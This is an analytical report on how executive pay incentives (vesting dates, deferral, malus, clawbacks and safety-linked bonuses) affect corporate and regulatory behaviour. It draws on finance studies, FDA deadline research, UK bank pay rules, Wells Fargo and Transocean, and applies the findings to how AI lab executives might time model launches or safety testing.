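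The comparison works best when the company set the vesting date long in advance. If a chief executive sells shares in May 2007, just after announcing a new product, she may have timed the announcement to get a better price, or she may have decided to sell because the announcement had raised the price. A vesting date of May 2007 set by a 2004 contract is much more informative, because the board could hardly have known in 2004 when good news would come. If good news tends to arrive in vesting months, executives are probably timing it.

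### Company news in vesting months

*Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2018) applied this method to 337,547 news items from American companies. When chief executives' stock vested, they sold some in the same month 57% of the time.

The researchers used vesting dates to predict the months in which a chief executive would sell shares. In those months, companies released 0.57 more items of discretionary news (news whose timing executives control, such as product announcements), an increase equal to 20% of the monthly average. The increase came from positive news. News with a fixed timetable, such as earnings reports, didn't increase, and discretionary news fell in the months just before and after vesting.

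One discretionary news item in a vesting month raised the share price by about 0.4% over 16 days, after adjusting for market movements. After 31 days the gain was only 0.25%. The executives typically sold within five days of the news. The average chief executive had $5.26 million of equity vest each year, on which a 0.4% gain is worth $21,040. Edmans and colleagues don't regard this as a major conflict between executives and shareholders.

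Norli (2014), in *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months*, a critique of the first draft, argued that the effect was tiny. In that draft, companies released about 2% more discretionary news in vesting months than in other months, or one extra item every 35 vesting months. The later figure of 20% is much larger partly because it measures the effect of an expected sale rather than the effect of a vesting month. If vesting raised the chance of a sale by 10 percentage points, for example, 0.57 extra items per expected sale would equal 0.057 extra items per vesting month.

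Norli also suggested an innocent explanation, that executives who fear accusations of insider dealing may publish everything they know before they sell. They would then publish bad news too, but the final version of the study found no increase in negative items.

Evidence from other industries suggests that a vesting date can delay an announcement as well as accelerate it. In the draft that Norli discussed, companies published 0.033 fewer discretionary news items than usual in the month before vesting and 0.014 fewer in the month after. If the missing items moved into the vesting month, about 70% of them were delayed and 30% were published early. This split is uncertain, because the fall in the month after vesting was barely significant and scheduled news also fell in both months in that draft. A lab executive whose shares vest in June might similarly hold back a model that was ready in May.

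Moving a press release takes almost no effort, whereas a lab can launch a model early only if it is nearly finished. A lab can also announce a model months before releasing it, as OpenAI did with o3, so an executive who wanted a higher share price could bring forward the announcement without changing the testing schedule. The study is therefore better evidence that executives would time a lab's announcements than that they would cut its tests short. But executives at labs can have far more money at stake. A 0.4% gain on a $50 million sale would be worth $200,000.

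### Cutting investment before a payday

Cutting investment costs a company more than rescheduling a press release. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen examined 26,724 quarters of data on American chief executives from 2006 to 2010 in *Equity Vesting and Investment* (2016). On average, $785,000 of a chief executive's equity vested in a quarter, but in 62% of quarters none did.

In quarters when unusually large amounts vested, companies' spending on research, development and equipment grew more slowly. For an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely a quantity varies) in the amount vesting, the slowdown was equal to 0.2% of the company's assets a year, or about $1.8 million for a company of median size, with $856 million in assets. Companies were also more likely in those quarters to issue optimistic earnings forecasts and to narrowly beat analysts' forecasts.

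Some chief executives spend too much, and the cuts may have been harmless if a coming share sale made them drop wasteful projects. But Edmans and colleagues found no sign that the companies were becoming more efficient in other ways. Boards might also have scheduled shares to vest when they expected fewer good investments. That probably does not explain the result, which held when the researchers counted only shares granted at least two years earlier, because few boards can foresee a bad quarter that far ahead.

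Edmans and two co-authors looked for long-term harm in a draft paper, *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (2019). Companies were more likely to buy back shares or acquire other businesses when a chief executive's equity was vesting. These companies' shares did better at first and worse in later years, which is hard to explain if the decisions were good.

As with research, a company pays for safety testing now and benefits later, so an executive who is about to sell shares might cut it. But a lab also needs research and equipment to build its next model. If it cut all its investment before such a sale, it would develop models more slowly, even if it released the current one sooner. The finding is therefore better evidence that labs may neglect testing than that they will make faster progress.

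The average chief executive in the sample also had $5.7 million of unvested equity, seven times the amount that vested in a quarter. Edmans and colleagues think this limited how much damage a rational executive would do for one sale. The restraint should be stronger at Anthropic, at least until the last restrictions end, because the founders must hold most of their shares for longer than other staff.

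### Options that vested early

Another test came from an American accounting standard, FAS 123-R, which required companies to start deducting the cost of employees' stock options from their reported profits. Options that had already vested were exempt, so many companies made unvested options vest early, which let staff exercise them sooner. Ladika and Sautner (2014), in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, counted more than 700 companies that did so. Executives who had expected to wait years could then profit immediately from a high share price.

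Companies that chose to vest options early may have differed from those that didn't, so Ladika and Sautner relied on differences in when companies had to adopt the rule. Each had to do so at the start of its own financial year. A company whose year began in July had to comply months before one whose year began in January, for reasons unrelated to its investment plans. In the final version of the study, published in 2020, they found that chief executives cut investment and reported higher short-term earnings after their options vested early.

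This result strengthens the case that vesting itself causes cuts, because it comes from a different source of variation. It also involves a larger shock than an ordinary vesting date does. A lab would create a similar shock if it suddenly let staff sell shares they had expected to hold for years.

Early vesting also made it easier for chief executives to leave. In a related study summarised by Edmans and colleagues, Ladika, Sautner and another researcher found that their voluntary departure rate rose from 6% to 19% a year once their options vested early. If key researchers left a lab after a payday, its next model could be delayed.

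Executives at listed companies can usually sell their shares once they vest. Sautner explains on a Frankfurt School blog that vesting is often the only explicit restriction. Staff at a private lab must also wait for a tender offer, so a study using only vesting dates would often miss the day they could sell.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Deadlines can cause haste even when nobody is about to sell shares. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in return for a promise to review new drugs within set times. By 2008 the agency aimed to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law required it to meet these targets. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

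In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (*The New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that FDA drug approvals bunched in the weeks before the agency's review deadlines. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. The first group had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later needing the FDA's most serious warning label.

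Few drugs are withdrawn, so these estimates were very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for withdrawals ran from 1.3 to 27.8. If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, the central estimate would imply that 10% of drugs approved just before a deadline were withdrawn, with a confidence interval of 2.6% to 36%.

With so few cases, a handful of mistakes can change the result. FDA staff wrote to the journal that the data contained errors and that they found no statistically significant link using the agency's own records. Carpenter and his colleagues acknowledged errors and corrected their data, but maintained that approvals just before a deadline were associated with more safety problems.

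A 2012 study by Carpenter and a different team, published in the *American Journal of Political Science*, also found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. This supports the original conclusion, though the two studies share a lead researcher and cover largely the same drugs.

Lauren Cohen, Umit Gurun and Danielle Li provided more independent support in 2021 with *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, a study of informal deadlines in several countries. Regulators approved more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and the drugs they approved at those times later had more reports of serious side effects.

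It is still possible that difficult drugs take longer to review, end up close to the deadline, and would have had more problems anyway. The informal deadlines help answer this objection, since a difficult drug is not obviously more likely to reach the end of its review just before a holiday. Reviewers may also have raised the right questions but had too little time to settle them. Carpenter's 2012 team found signs in records of the FDA's expert committees that deadlines cut short the last stage of discussion.

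Drug reviewers work for a public agency and don't profit from an approval. Their main deadlines are public, so everyone can see when they miss one. A lab sets its own launch date, often in private, and can move it without explanation. This should make a lab's deadlines less damaging, unless a rival's launch or a promise to customers makes the date hard to move. December and the end of the month are more like a lab's internal targets than the public deadlines are, because nobody had ordered regulators to finish by then.

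In one respect, a promised launch date may put more pressure on a lab's testers than the FDA's deadlines put on its reviewers. The FDA can meet a deadline by rejecting a drug or asking for more data, but a lab can meet a launch date only by releasing the model.

### Narrow votes on long-term pay

If early paydays make executives short-sighted, later ones might make them more patient. Simply comparing companies that use long-term pay with those that don't would prove little, because they may differ in many other ways. Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, addressed this problem by comparing companies where shareholder proposals for more long-term executive pay narrowly passed with those where they narrowly failed. A company where a proposal gets 50.1% of the vote should be much like one where it gets 49.9%, so the outcome of such a close vote is close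 to random.

One study collected 808 shareholder proposals from 1997 to 2012 that asked companies to give executives long-term rewards, such as shares they couldn't sell for some years. Sixty-five passed or failed by five percentage points or less. Boards were free to ignore the votes, but long-term pay rose substantially after a proposal passed.

On the day of the vote, a narrow win raised a company's share price by 1.14% compared with a narrow loss. Flammer and Bansal estimated this by fitting a curve to all 808 votes. The estimate rises to 1.42% using only the 65 closest votes, and to 2.28% using only the 19 votes within two and a half points, but that last sample is too small for the result to be significant at the usual threshold.

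Profits didn't improve at first, but two to four years after the vote, annual operating profit was higher by 0.9% of assets. Research spending rose by about 0.4% of assets, from an average of 3.9%, and the companies produced more patents. More of these patents were either great successes or complete failures, which suggests that executives took greater risks in research.

Long-term pay may therefore encourage a lab to invest more in slow work such as safety research, but it could also encourage ambitious and risky projects. It might also speed up a race, because an executive paid on results ten years from now has a strong reason to be first if she expects the winner to keep its lead.

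Companies that adopted long-term pay scored better on their treatment of employees and the environment, but their scores for customers and wider society showed no clear change. Most harm from an unsafe AI model would fall on customers and wider society. Flammer and Bansal warn against applying their results to companies without activist shareholders. They studied mostly large listed companies, whereas OpenAI is still private and Anthropic's public shareholders can't outvote its founders.

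### Applying the method to AI models

Counting Anthropic's launches before its quarterly results would be a simple version of the vesting-month method. A researcher extending the method to several labs would have to exclude any share sale scheduled after the lab knew when a model would be ready. That rules out many tender offers, because a company can arrange one to follow a successful launch.

She could check the result against launches whose dates the lab doesn't control, such as those that depend on a government's decision. Edmans and colleagues did the same with scheduled news. If those launches also clustered around paydays, the pattern would probably have some other cause.

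The main obstacle is the small number of launches. Suppose five labs each launch six main models a year, and a quarter of months include a payday. The table shows how many launches a researcher would need for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual significance threshold.

| Increase in the launch rate in payday months | Launches needed | Years needed at 30 launches a year |
|---|---|---|
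| 20% | about 1,200 | 40 |
| 50% | about 220 | 7 |
| 100% | about 70 | just over 2 |

She could detect a very strong effect within a few years, but not one as small as the effect on company news. Even these figures are optimistic, because they are calculated as if each launch were independent. If one lab's launch prompts two others, the three provide little more evidence than one. Counting minor updates would enlarge the sample, but executives have less to gain from rushing them.

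Pay records are another obstacle. Alphabet and Meta disclose their top executives' share awards, but a model launch affects their share prices less. OpenAI's vesting dates are private. Anthropic is the most promising case because it is listed, so its leaders now have to report their share sales.

A researcher with a lab's internal records of testing time would need far fewer launches. Suppose testers usually have 30 days, but only 20 when the people who approve the launch are about to sell shares. If testing times typically vary by about ten days either way, she could detect that difference with roughly 16 launches near a share sale and 16 at other times. As the drug researchers did for drugs, she could also count how often the lab had to withdraw or restrict a model after launch, although serious problems may be too rare to show a pattern.

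## Deferred pay and clawbacks in banks and listed companies

For more than fifteen years, regulators have made large banks defer part of senior staff's bonuses. More recently, listed companies in the United States have had to adopt clawback policies. Both groups have had time to comply with the rules and to find ways around them.

### Why regulators turned to pay after 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, a banker could collect a bonus for one year's profits and keep it even if the deals behind those profits later lost money. In *CP16/24* (2024), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises UK banks, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) count such bonuses among the causes of the crisis. The Federal Reserve said in its 2010 guidance that pay that suits a bank's shareholders may still not protect the bank's soundness.

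The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national regulators, published principles for bankers' pay in April 2009 and detailed standards that September. In the standards, the FSB (2009) asked large financial institutions to defer 40% to 60% of the variable pay of staff who can expose them to serious risk, and more than 60% for the most senior. The deferral should last at least three years, and more than half of variable pay should come in shares or something similar. A bank should also cancel unvested pay if the banker's division loses money. The FSB calls this clawback, but UK regulators would call it malus.

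Two other standards address weaknesses that theorists have identified. Staff must promise not to insure themselves against losing deferred pay, because such insurance would remove their financial reason to be careful. Banks should also set the pay of risk and compliance staff independently of the departments they check, which is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies they should do.

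### What the UK rules require

The UK turned these standards into rules in 2010. They cover "material risk takers", the staff whose decisions can seriously affect a bank's safety. Staff usually qualify because of their role, but banks must also consider their best-paid 0.3%. Six large UK banks reported between 4,400 and 4,900 risk takers a year from 2014 to 2019, according to *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022).

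A bank can exempt a risk taker from deferral if she earns no more than £660,000 and no more than a third of her pay is bonus. Small firms do not have to apply deferral, malus or clawback.

The minimum wait has changed several times. "Senior managers" here are the top decision-makers to whom a bank must assign named responsibilities.

| Rules from | Minimum deferral |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Three to five years for all risk takers (most banks chose three) |
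| 2016 | Seven years for senior managers, five for some other senior staff, three for the rest |
| 2020 | The three-year minimum rises to four |
| October 2025 | Four years for all risk takers |

Banks can apply malus until deferred pay vests, and clawback for five to seven years from the award date. From 2016, the clawback period could extend to ten years for senior managers in some circumstances.

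Under the final rules in the PRA's *PS21/25* (2025), a bank must defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that. For a £1 million bonus, the bank must defer £468,000. Under the old rule, it would have had to defer £600,000, because the 60% rate applied to the whole bonus once it passed £500,000.

### Why the UK shortened the wait

The regulators said they wanted simpler rules and were responding to banks' complaints that long deferral made it hard to recruit from abroad and from other sectors, including technology. The Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had called the UK an international outlier on deferral, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Sam Woods, who heads the PRA, said the changes would not bring back the reckless pay of the years before 2008, according to FStech's *Bank of England halves banker bonus deferral to four years*.

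The PRA examined the time between risky decisions at banks and the discovery of the harm. In recent years, 70% of the bad outcomes came to light within four years, but less than half did within three. The PRA used this finding to reject one respondent's request for a three-year minimum.

A four-year minimum protects less than it appears to, because the pay vests in instalments. Senior managers used to receive nothing until the third year. Now a quarter can vest every year from the first. For a senior manager with a £1 million bonus, malus could reach these amounts if the bank paid as early as the rules allow:

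| Years since the award | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| 1 | £600,000 | £351,000 |
| 2 | £600,000 | £234,000 |
| 3 | £480,000 | £117,000 |
| 4 | £360,000 | £0 |
| 5 | £240,000 | £0 |
| 6 | £120,000 | £0 |

More than half of the bad outcomes in the PRA's data took over three years to emerge. If the bank awarded the bonus a year after the decision, it could cancel at most £234,000 by the time it discovered one of these outcomes. Under the old rules, it could still have cancelled the full £600,000 for another year.

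The regulators answer that a bank can also cut bonuses the manager earned in other years, freeze her awards during an investigation, or claw back bonuses already paid. A bank may also defer bonuses for longer than the minimum. These safeguards are reasonable for a manager who stays and keeps earning bonuses, but one who has left has no later bonuses to cut.

In 2024 the UK regulators proposed deferring bonuses for five years for senior managers and four for everyone else, and called it crucial to keep the two periods different. Eleven months later, after twenty responses to the consultation, they removed the difference. They also let banks apply the shorter wait to bonuses already awarded. A senior manager who made a risky decision in 2022, expecting to wait until 2030 for the last of her bonus, may now receive it years earlier. Deferral deters risky decisions only if people believe the wait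 will last, and the UK has shown that a government can shorten it after the bonus is awarded.

Other countries have been revising their rules too. After Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the FSB reviewed the rules and found that 14 of 29 jurisdictions had changed theirs since 2021, according to Guerdon Associates' *Risk and Pay* (2024).

### Did the rules make banks safer?

*Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk* (Kleymenova and Tuna, 2021) examined systemic risk, the danger that trouble at one company spreads through the financial system, after the UK introduced its code in 2010. It measured how much each company contributed to that danger and how vulnerable the company was to it. Both measures rose after 2010 at UK banks and at other UK companies, but less at the banks.

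This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that banks became safe. Regulators also made banks hold more capital after the crisis, and a comparison with companies outside banking can't easily separate the effect of the capital rules from that of the pay rules. In an earlier draft, *Regulation of Executive Compensation*, Kleymenova and Tuna (2016) also found that UK banks deferred more of their bonuses, so the code did change pay as regulators intended.

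The code may also have driven executives away. More chief executives left UK banks voluntarily than left other UK companies. A bank loses if the leavers were its best managers, but it may gain if they were those who most wanted quick rewards. The finding doesn't distinguish between these groups.

### How banks responded to longer deferral

The 2016 change lengthened the deferral period for some risk takers but not for their colleagues in the same banks, which makes it easier to study deferral by itself. Sakalauskaite and Harris compared the two groups using confidential data that banks had sent to the PRA. They could follow 778 people through all four years from 2014 to 2017.

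Between 2015 and 2016, total pay rose by 8.9% for staff who had to wait longer for their deferred pay and by 6.8% for other staff. Banks may have been compensating people for the delay, as Hoffmann and colleagues' model predicts. For staff whose deferral period went from three years to five, the difference was 1.5 percentage points and only weakly significant.

At an interest rate of 4%, spreading a payment over five years instead of three lowers its value by about 3.5%. Bonuses made up roughly half of these staff's pay, and roughly half of each bonus was deferred, so the longer wait cost them about 0.9% of total pay. That would explain a little over half of the extra raise. The rest could be compensation for a greater risk of losing the money, or might be unrelated to deferral.

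Pay rose fastest, by 13.6%, for the senior managers who now had to wait seven years for deferred pay. But in the same year the UK made senior managers personally accountable for their areas, and they may have wanted more pay in return. Some staff may also have received promotions, which the data do not record. Sakalauskaite and Harris therefore don't claim that deferral alone raised pay.

Banks also reduced the deferral they applied beyond the legal minimum. On average, the same senior managers had 12.8% of their bonus deferred above that minimum in 2015 and 6.9% in 2016. This undid only a small part of the reform, since the total share deferred fell from 70% to 64% while the wait for deferred pay grew by at least two years.

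The evidence that deferral led banks to replace bonuses with salary is weaker than the regulators suggested. In 2024 they cited Sakalauskaite and Harris to support the claim that longer deferral had raised the proportion of fixed pay, and gave this as a reason to shorten deferral periods. But the paper found no significant difference in that proportion between staff with longer deferral and other staff. It found that a different rule, the bonus cap, had caused a shift towards fixed pay. The PRA's own evaluation may have contained better evidence.

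### The bonus cap

In 2014 the European Union, which then included the UK, limited bankers' bonuses to 100% of fixed pay, or 200% if shareholders agreed. *Does the bonus cap work?* (Bank Underground, 2023) explains that deferral and malus expose a banker to later losses, while the cap limits her gain from a risky bet. Studies of European bank pay can easily confuse the effects of the cap with those of deferral and malus, because all three applied to the same people at the same time.

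Banks got round the cap almost immediately by creating "role-based allowances", monthly payments that counted as fixed pay but were easier to withdraw than a salary. Sakalauskaite and Harris found that when risk takers' bonuses came close to the 200% limit, their fixed pay grew about 5% more in the following year than that of colleagues further from it. Their total pay grew no more slowly. Only about 4% of the sample were that close to the limit, so the cost to the banks was small, but these staff had the largest bonuses relative to their salaries.

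The switch also weakened deferral, because a bank can cancel a deferred bonus after a scandal but not an allowance it has already paid in cash. So a rule meant to discourage reckless risk-taking reduced the amount of pay that employees could lose under other rules.

Colonnello, Koetter and Wagner (2018) found no evidence that the bonus cap made banks less risky, and risk appeared to rise on several of their measures. More chief executives left, mainly at poorly performing banks. The UK opposed the cap from the start and abolished it in October 2023.

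The UK's removal of the bonus cap gives researchers a better test, because it left deferral, malus and clawback in place. Yerramilli (2025) studies this change and argues that doing so avoids the overlapping reforms that complicate research on the 2010 and 2014 rules. He finds signs that banks' "bonus culture" persists, so pay may be slow to adjust when the law changes. *How Removing Limits on Bankers' Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025), a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, states that there was no empirical evidence that restricting pay is necessary or sufficient to reduce bank risk. That is fair for the cap but too broad for the 2010 code, given Kleymenova and Tuna's results.

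### How often banks cancel or recover pay

A power to cancel bonuses won't deter anyone if banks never use it. There is no reliable public count of how often they do. Under the FSB's standards, each bank should publish an annual total of the deferred pay it has cut, but that total doesn't show how many people were at fault and kept their money.

PRA staff looked at cases in which a UK bank had applied malus to at least one employee, and found that no senior manager lost any pay in 80% of them. The PRA had already told banks that penalties should not be limited to the person who broke the rules. In 2025 it required them to consider cutting the pay of managers further up the chain. Banks do not have to make the cuts, however, and the PRA declined to say how serious an incident has to be for the requirement to apply.

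Penalties can also be tiny compared with the harm. In 2012 Lloyds cut the deferred bonuses of 13 current and former executives by about £1.5 million after mis-selling insurance. The bank had set aside £3.2 billion, roughly two thousand times as much, to compensate the customers.

The first difficulty is often proving who was at fault. Several committees may have approved a bad decision, and a manager can say that nobody told her about the risk. UK banks can freeze deferred pay while they investigate, so a long inquiry doesn't rule out malus. With clawback, if a former employee refuses to return the money, the bank may have to sue and reveal its own failures in court. Some laws, such as California's, also restrict employers from taking back wages they have paid.

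A clawback can take more from an executive than she kept, because she has already paid tax on the bonus. Suppose she received a $1 million bonus and paid 40% of it in tax. If the company demands the full $1 million, she has to repay $400,000 more than she kept, and she may not get the tax back. If it demands only $600,000, she returns just what she kept.

A banker who changes jobs can also escape malus. She normally forfeits her deferred bonus when she resigns, but the new employer often replaces it to attract her, and her old bank cannot reduce the replacement itself. Since 2017, UK rules have let the old bank ask the new one to reduce such awards, though rules of this kind work only if they bind both employers.

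### Wells Fargo

The best-documented recovery of bankers' pay took place at Wells Fargo, a large American bank. Branch managers pressed staff to meet high sales targets by selling each customer several products. Many employees met the targets by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank first estimated that there might be about two million such accounts. It dismissed about 5,300 people over five years for these practices but kept the targets.

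In September 2016, American regulators and the city of Los Angeles announced penalties of $185 million against Wells Fargo. The bank's independent directors then commissioned an inquiry. Over six months, its lawyers conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents, according to the bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017).

The inquiry blamed Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch network, and John Stumpf, the chief executive. *Wells Fargo Board Blames Ex-CEO, Other Exec for Much of Fake Account* (Keller, 2017) reports that senior managers had ignored warnings for more than a decade. They treated the dismissed employees as individual wrongdoers and played down the number of dismissals when the board asked. Tolstedt was "scared to death" of changes that might hurt her sales figures, according to Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives*.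 Stumpf called her the best banker in America.

| | Cancelled in September 2016 | Further action in April 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| John Stumpf | $41 million in unvested shares | $28 million that the bank had already paid him |
| Carrie Tolstedt | $19 million in unvested shares | $47 million in share options |

Wells Fargo (2017) announced that the total, including other executives, passed $180 million, almost as much as the penalties that had set off the scandal. The D&O Diary (2017) notes that the bank described its clawbacks as "among the largest in corporate history". But of the $135 million in the table, the bank had already paid out only the $28 million it recovered from Stumpf. It still controlled the other four-fifths and cancelled it. Even with strong evidence, public support and a large legal budget, the bank relied mainly on cancelling pay it had not yet handed over.

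The board could have acted sooner. The *Los Angeles Times* had described the pressure on staff in 2013, and the directors' report says that managers told the board in February 2014 that sales practices were a significant risk. In late 2015 leading directors urged Stumpf to remove Tolstedt, but he refused. The bank announced her retirement in July 2016 but did not cancel any of her shares until 27 September, less than three weeks after the regulators announced their penalties and a week after senators had questioned Stumpf in public.

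The directors' explanation is that they didn't know how bad the problem was. They say they first learned that the bank had dismissed 5,300 people when the penalties became public. Keller's account of executives playing down the dismissals supports this. However, the directors were reporting on events under their own supervision, so they had an interest in blaming the executives.

The contract was a second obstacle. The bank justified cancelling Tolstedt's options by finding that it could have dismissed her for cause. Before the scandal, it would have had to make that finding about one of its most successful executives while her division was still reporting excellent sales. A board has little reason to do this when profits are good and the harm falls on customers. Malus at Wells Fargo therefore punished executives for harm that outsiders had already exposed, and did not help expose it earlier.

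### Clawbacks at American listed companies

Wells Fargo's directors chose to recover pay, but since late 2023 almost every company listed in the United States has been required to do so if it has to correct a material error in its published accounts. Under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, adopted in October 2022, the company must recover any bonus that its executives would not have earned on the correct figures. The rule covers the three financial years before the correction.

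Suppose a company paid its chief executive $2 million because it reported a profit of $500 million, but the true profit was $450 million, which would have earned her only $1.5 million. She has to return $500,000, even if she knew nothing about the error and has since left. The company must recover the pre-tax amount and may not insure her against the loss. It can leave the money unrecovered only in narrow circumstances, such as when hiring lawyers would cost more than it could recover.

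The SEC's rule avoids many of the obstacles that banks face. Nobody has to prove fault, the board has little discretion, and simple arithmetic often determines the amount. But the rule applies only when a company has to correct its financial statements. Wells Fargo's customers paid only a few million dollars in fees on the false accounts, far too little to distort the results of a bank earning about $20 billion a year. The bank did not have to correct its statements, so the rule would have recovered nothing from Stumpf or Tolstedt.

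The rule also covers only pay that depends on financial results or the share price. It doesn't cover shares that vest only because an executive stays at the company, and it wouldn't cover a bonus for releasing a product by a certain date.

### The American bank rule that never arrived

The SEC's rule comes from the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main American reform after the financial crisis. Another part of the act, Section 956, required six federal agencies to write a joint rule against bank pay that encourages inappropriate risks. They proposed one in 2011 and a stricter one in 2016.

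According to Guerdon Associates' *US slowly moves to comply with international banker incentives*, the 2016 version would have made the largest banks defer 60% of top executives' incentive pay for at least four years, and medium-sized banks 50% for three. It also included a seven-year clawback for misconduct. In 2024 some of the agencies revived the proposal, but the Federal Reserve and the SEC did not join them. By the end of 2025, fifteen years after Congress asked for a rule, the agencies had not adopted one.

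Large American banks started deferring pay anyway, and by 2011, after supervisors had reviewed their practices, they were holding back an average of more than 60% of senior executives' incentive pay. So supervisors can change pay without a detailed law, at least when they inspect a firm regularly and it needs their goodwill. The amount deferred is a poor guide to whether a bank will use its power to cancel the money, as Wells Fargo's delay showed.

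### Managing profits in ways a clawback can't reach

Many American companies adopted clawbacks voluntarily before the SEC required them. *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption of Compensation Clawback Provisions* (Chan, Chen, Chen and Yu, 2015) studies how these companies' behaviour changed after they adopted clawbacks.

A manager who wants to report a higher profit can change the accounting or change the business. In the accounts, she might assume that more customers will pay their bills than is likely. If that assumption proves indefensible, the company may have to correct its accounts, which can trigger the clawback. She could instead cancel a research project, or offer discounts in December to attract customers who would have bought in January. Those choices may damage the company, but the accounts are still accurate, so no clawback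 applies.

Chan and colleagues found that after adopting clawbacks, companies used less aggressive accounting but made more changes to the business to manage reported profits. The total amount of profit management did not fall. The shift was strongest at companies under pressure to meet short-term targets, such as those with many short-term investors. Profits and share prices improved at first, but the improvement reversed after about three years.

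These companies chose to adopt clawbacks, so the pattern may have another cause, such as a new finance director who arrived at the same time and was stricter about accounting. But it is what one would expect if managers still wanted to hit their targets and the clawback made only one way of doing so riskier. The clawback may even have left shareholders worse off, because a misleading estimate can be corrected later, while a cancelled research project may be lost for good.

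Both the bonus cap and the longer deferral requirement changed the parts of pay they targeted, and banks responded by adjusting the parts they didn't cover. Banks offset the cap almost completely by replacing bonuses with allowances. They offset the deferral requirement only slightly, cutting some of their voluntary deferral but still holding more money for longer.

### Effects that nobody has measured

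Ten years after the UK introduced its rules, Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022) wrote that evidence of how the rules affected pay and behaviour was still limited. Researchers can observe pay, departures and share prices, but not whether a banker turned down a risky loan because she might lose her bonus. Laboratory experiments suggest that malus can make people more cautious, but nobody has shown how much of that effect remains in a bank where managers expect to keep their deferred pay.

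The 2025 reform cut senior managers' minimum wait for deferred pay from seven years to four, which was already the minimum for many of their colleagues. If the longer wait had pushed up senior managers' pay, their pay should now grow more slowly than their colleagues'. Banks that voluntarily keep the longer wait would provide another comparison, although the most cautious banks are probably the most likely to keep it.

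Researchers could see the effect on pay within a year or two, but the effect on risk will take much longer to appear. If the PRA's figures still hold, about three in ten of the harmful decisions that bankers make in 2026 will remain undiscovered in 2030, when the last deferred pay from 2026 is about to vest.

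## Pay tied to safety in hazardous industries and software

Safety-linked pay, unlike malus and clawback, usually ties part of each year's bonus to a safety score. Oil and aircraft companies have used it for years, and Microsoft has used it for cybersecurity since 2024.

Suppose an executive has a target bonus of $1 million and safety has a weight of 20%. She earns $200,000 for a safety score of 100%, $300,000 for a score of 150%, and nothing for a score of zero. If hurrying a project would add $250,000 to the rest of her bonus, she would gain $50,000 overall even if her safety score fell from 100% to zero. The effect of tying pay to safety also depends on who awards the score and what they measure.

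### Scoring disasters that rarely happen

A company that has a disaster once every 20 years on average gets through 95% of years without one, and a company that is twice as safe gets through 97.5%. A bonus for avoiding disasters would pay out almost every year at both companies, and a board would need decades of results to tell which was safer.

Companies therefore tend to measure safety by events that happen often, such as injuries. This works only if small accidents and disasters have the same causes. For example, better gloves can reduce the injury count without reducing the risk of an explosion.

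An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the site's bonus plan gave cost a weight of 50% and safety only 10%. The plan measured safety by the injury rate, which in 2004 had been the lowest in the refinery's history. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its equipment and processes were safe.

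### Transocean's "best year"

Transocean owned and operated the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP had hired to drill in the Gulf of Mexico. On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the rig killed 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. Managers from both companies were on board that day to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work.

In April 2011, Transocean told shareholders that 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history". Transocean (2011), a letter to the SEC, quotes this statement, which the SEC had asked the company to justify.

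Transocean based 25% of executives' target bonuses on safety, according to its *Form 10-K/A*, an amended annual report. Half of that depended on the number of injuries and illnesses needing more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked. A death counted as one case, the same as an injury that needed stitches. The other half depended on how serious each incident could have been, scored from 1 point for minor first aid to 30 for a death. Local managers assigned the points and the company reviewed them.

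| Year | Injury rate | Severity rate | Employee deaths | What the board's pay committee did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 0.86 | 34.0 | 2 | Cancelled the safety part of the bonus |
| 2009 | 0.77 | 41.5 | 4 | Cancelled the whole bonus |
| 2010 | 0.74 | 35.4 | 9 | Cancelled the half of the safety part based on injuries |

Transocean's severity rate was lower in 2008 than in 2010, but in 2009 the company changed how it calculated the rate. Under the new method, the 2008 rate would have been 43.5.

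The nine deaths made little difference to either measure. The company had about 150 recordable cases and 7,133 severity points in 2010, and the deaths accounted for at most 270 of those points. Under the company's formulas, without those deaths executives' bonuses would have been higher by only about 5% of target, or roughly $45,000 for the chief executive, Steven Newman.

The formulas produced a safety score of 115%. Newman recommended cancelling the injury half, and the committee agreed, which reduced the score to 67.4%. Transocean had missed its financial targets, so the total came to 44.8% of target. Newman received $374,062, according to Claims Journal's *Transocean Executives Get Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Oil Spill Deaths* (2011). About $140,000 of this was for safety, and the rest was for introducing a new computer system. Both amounts were small compared with his total pay of $5.8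 million.

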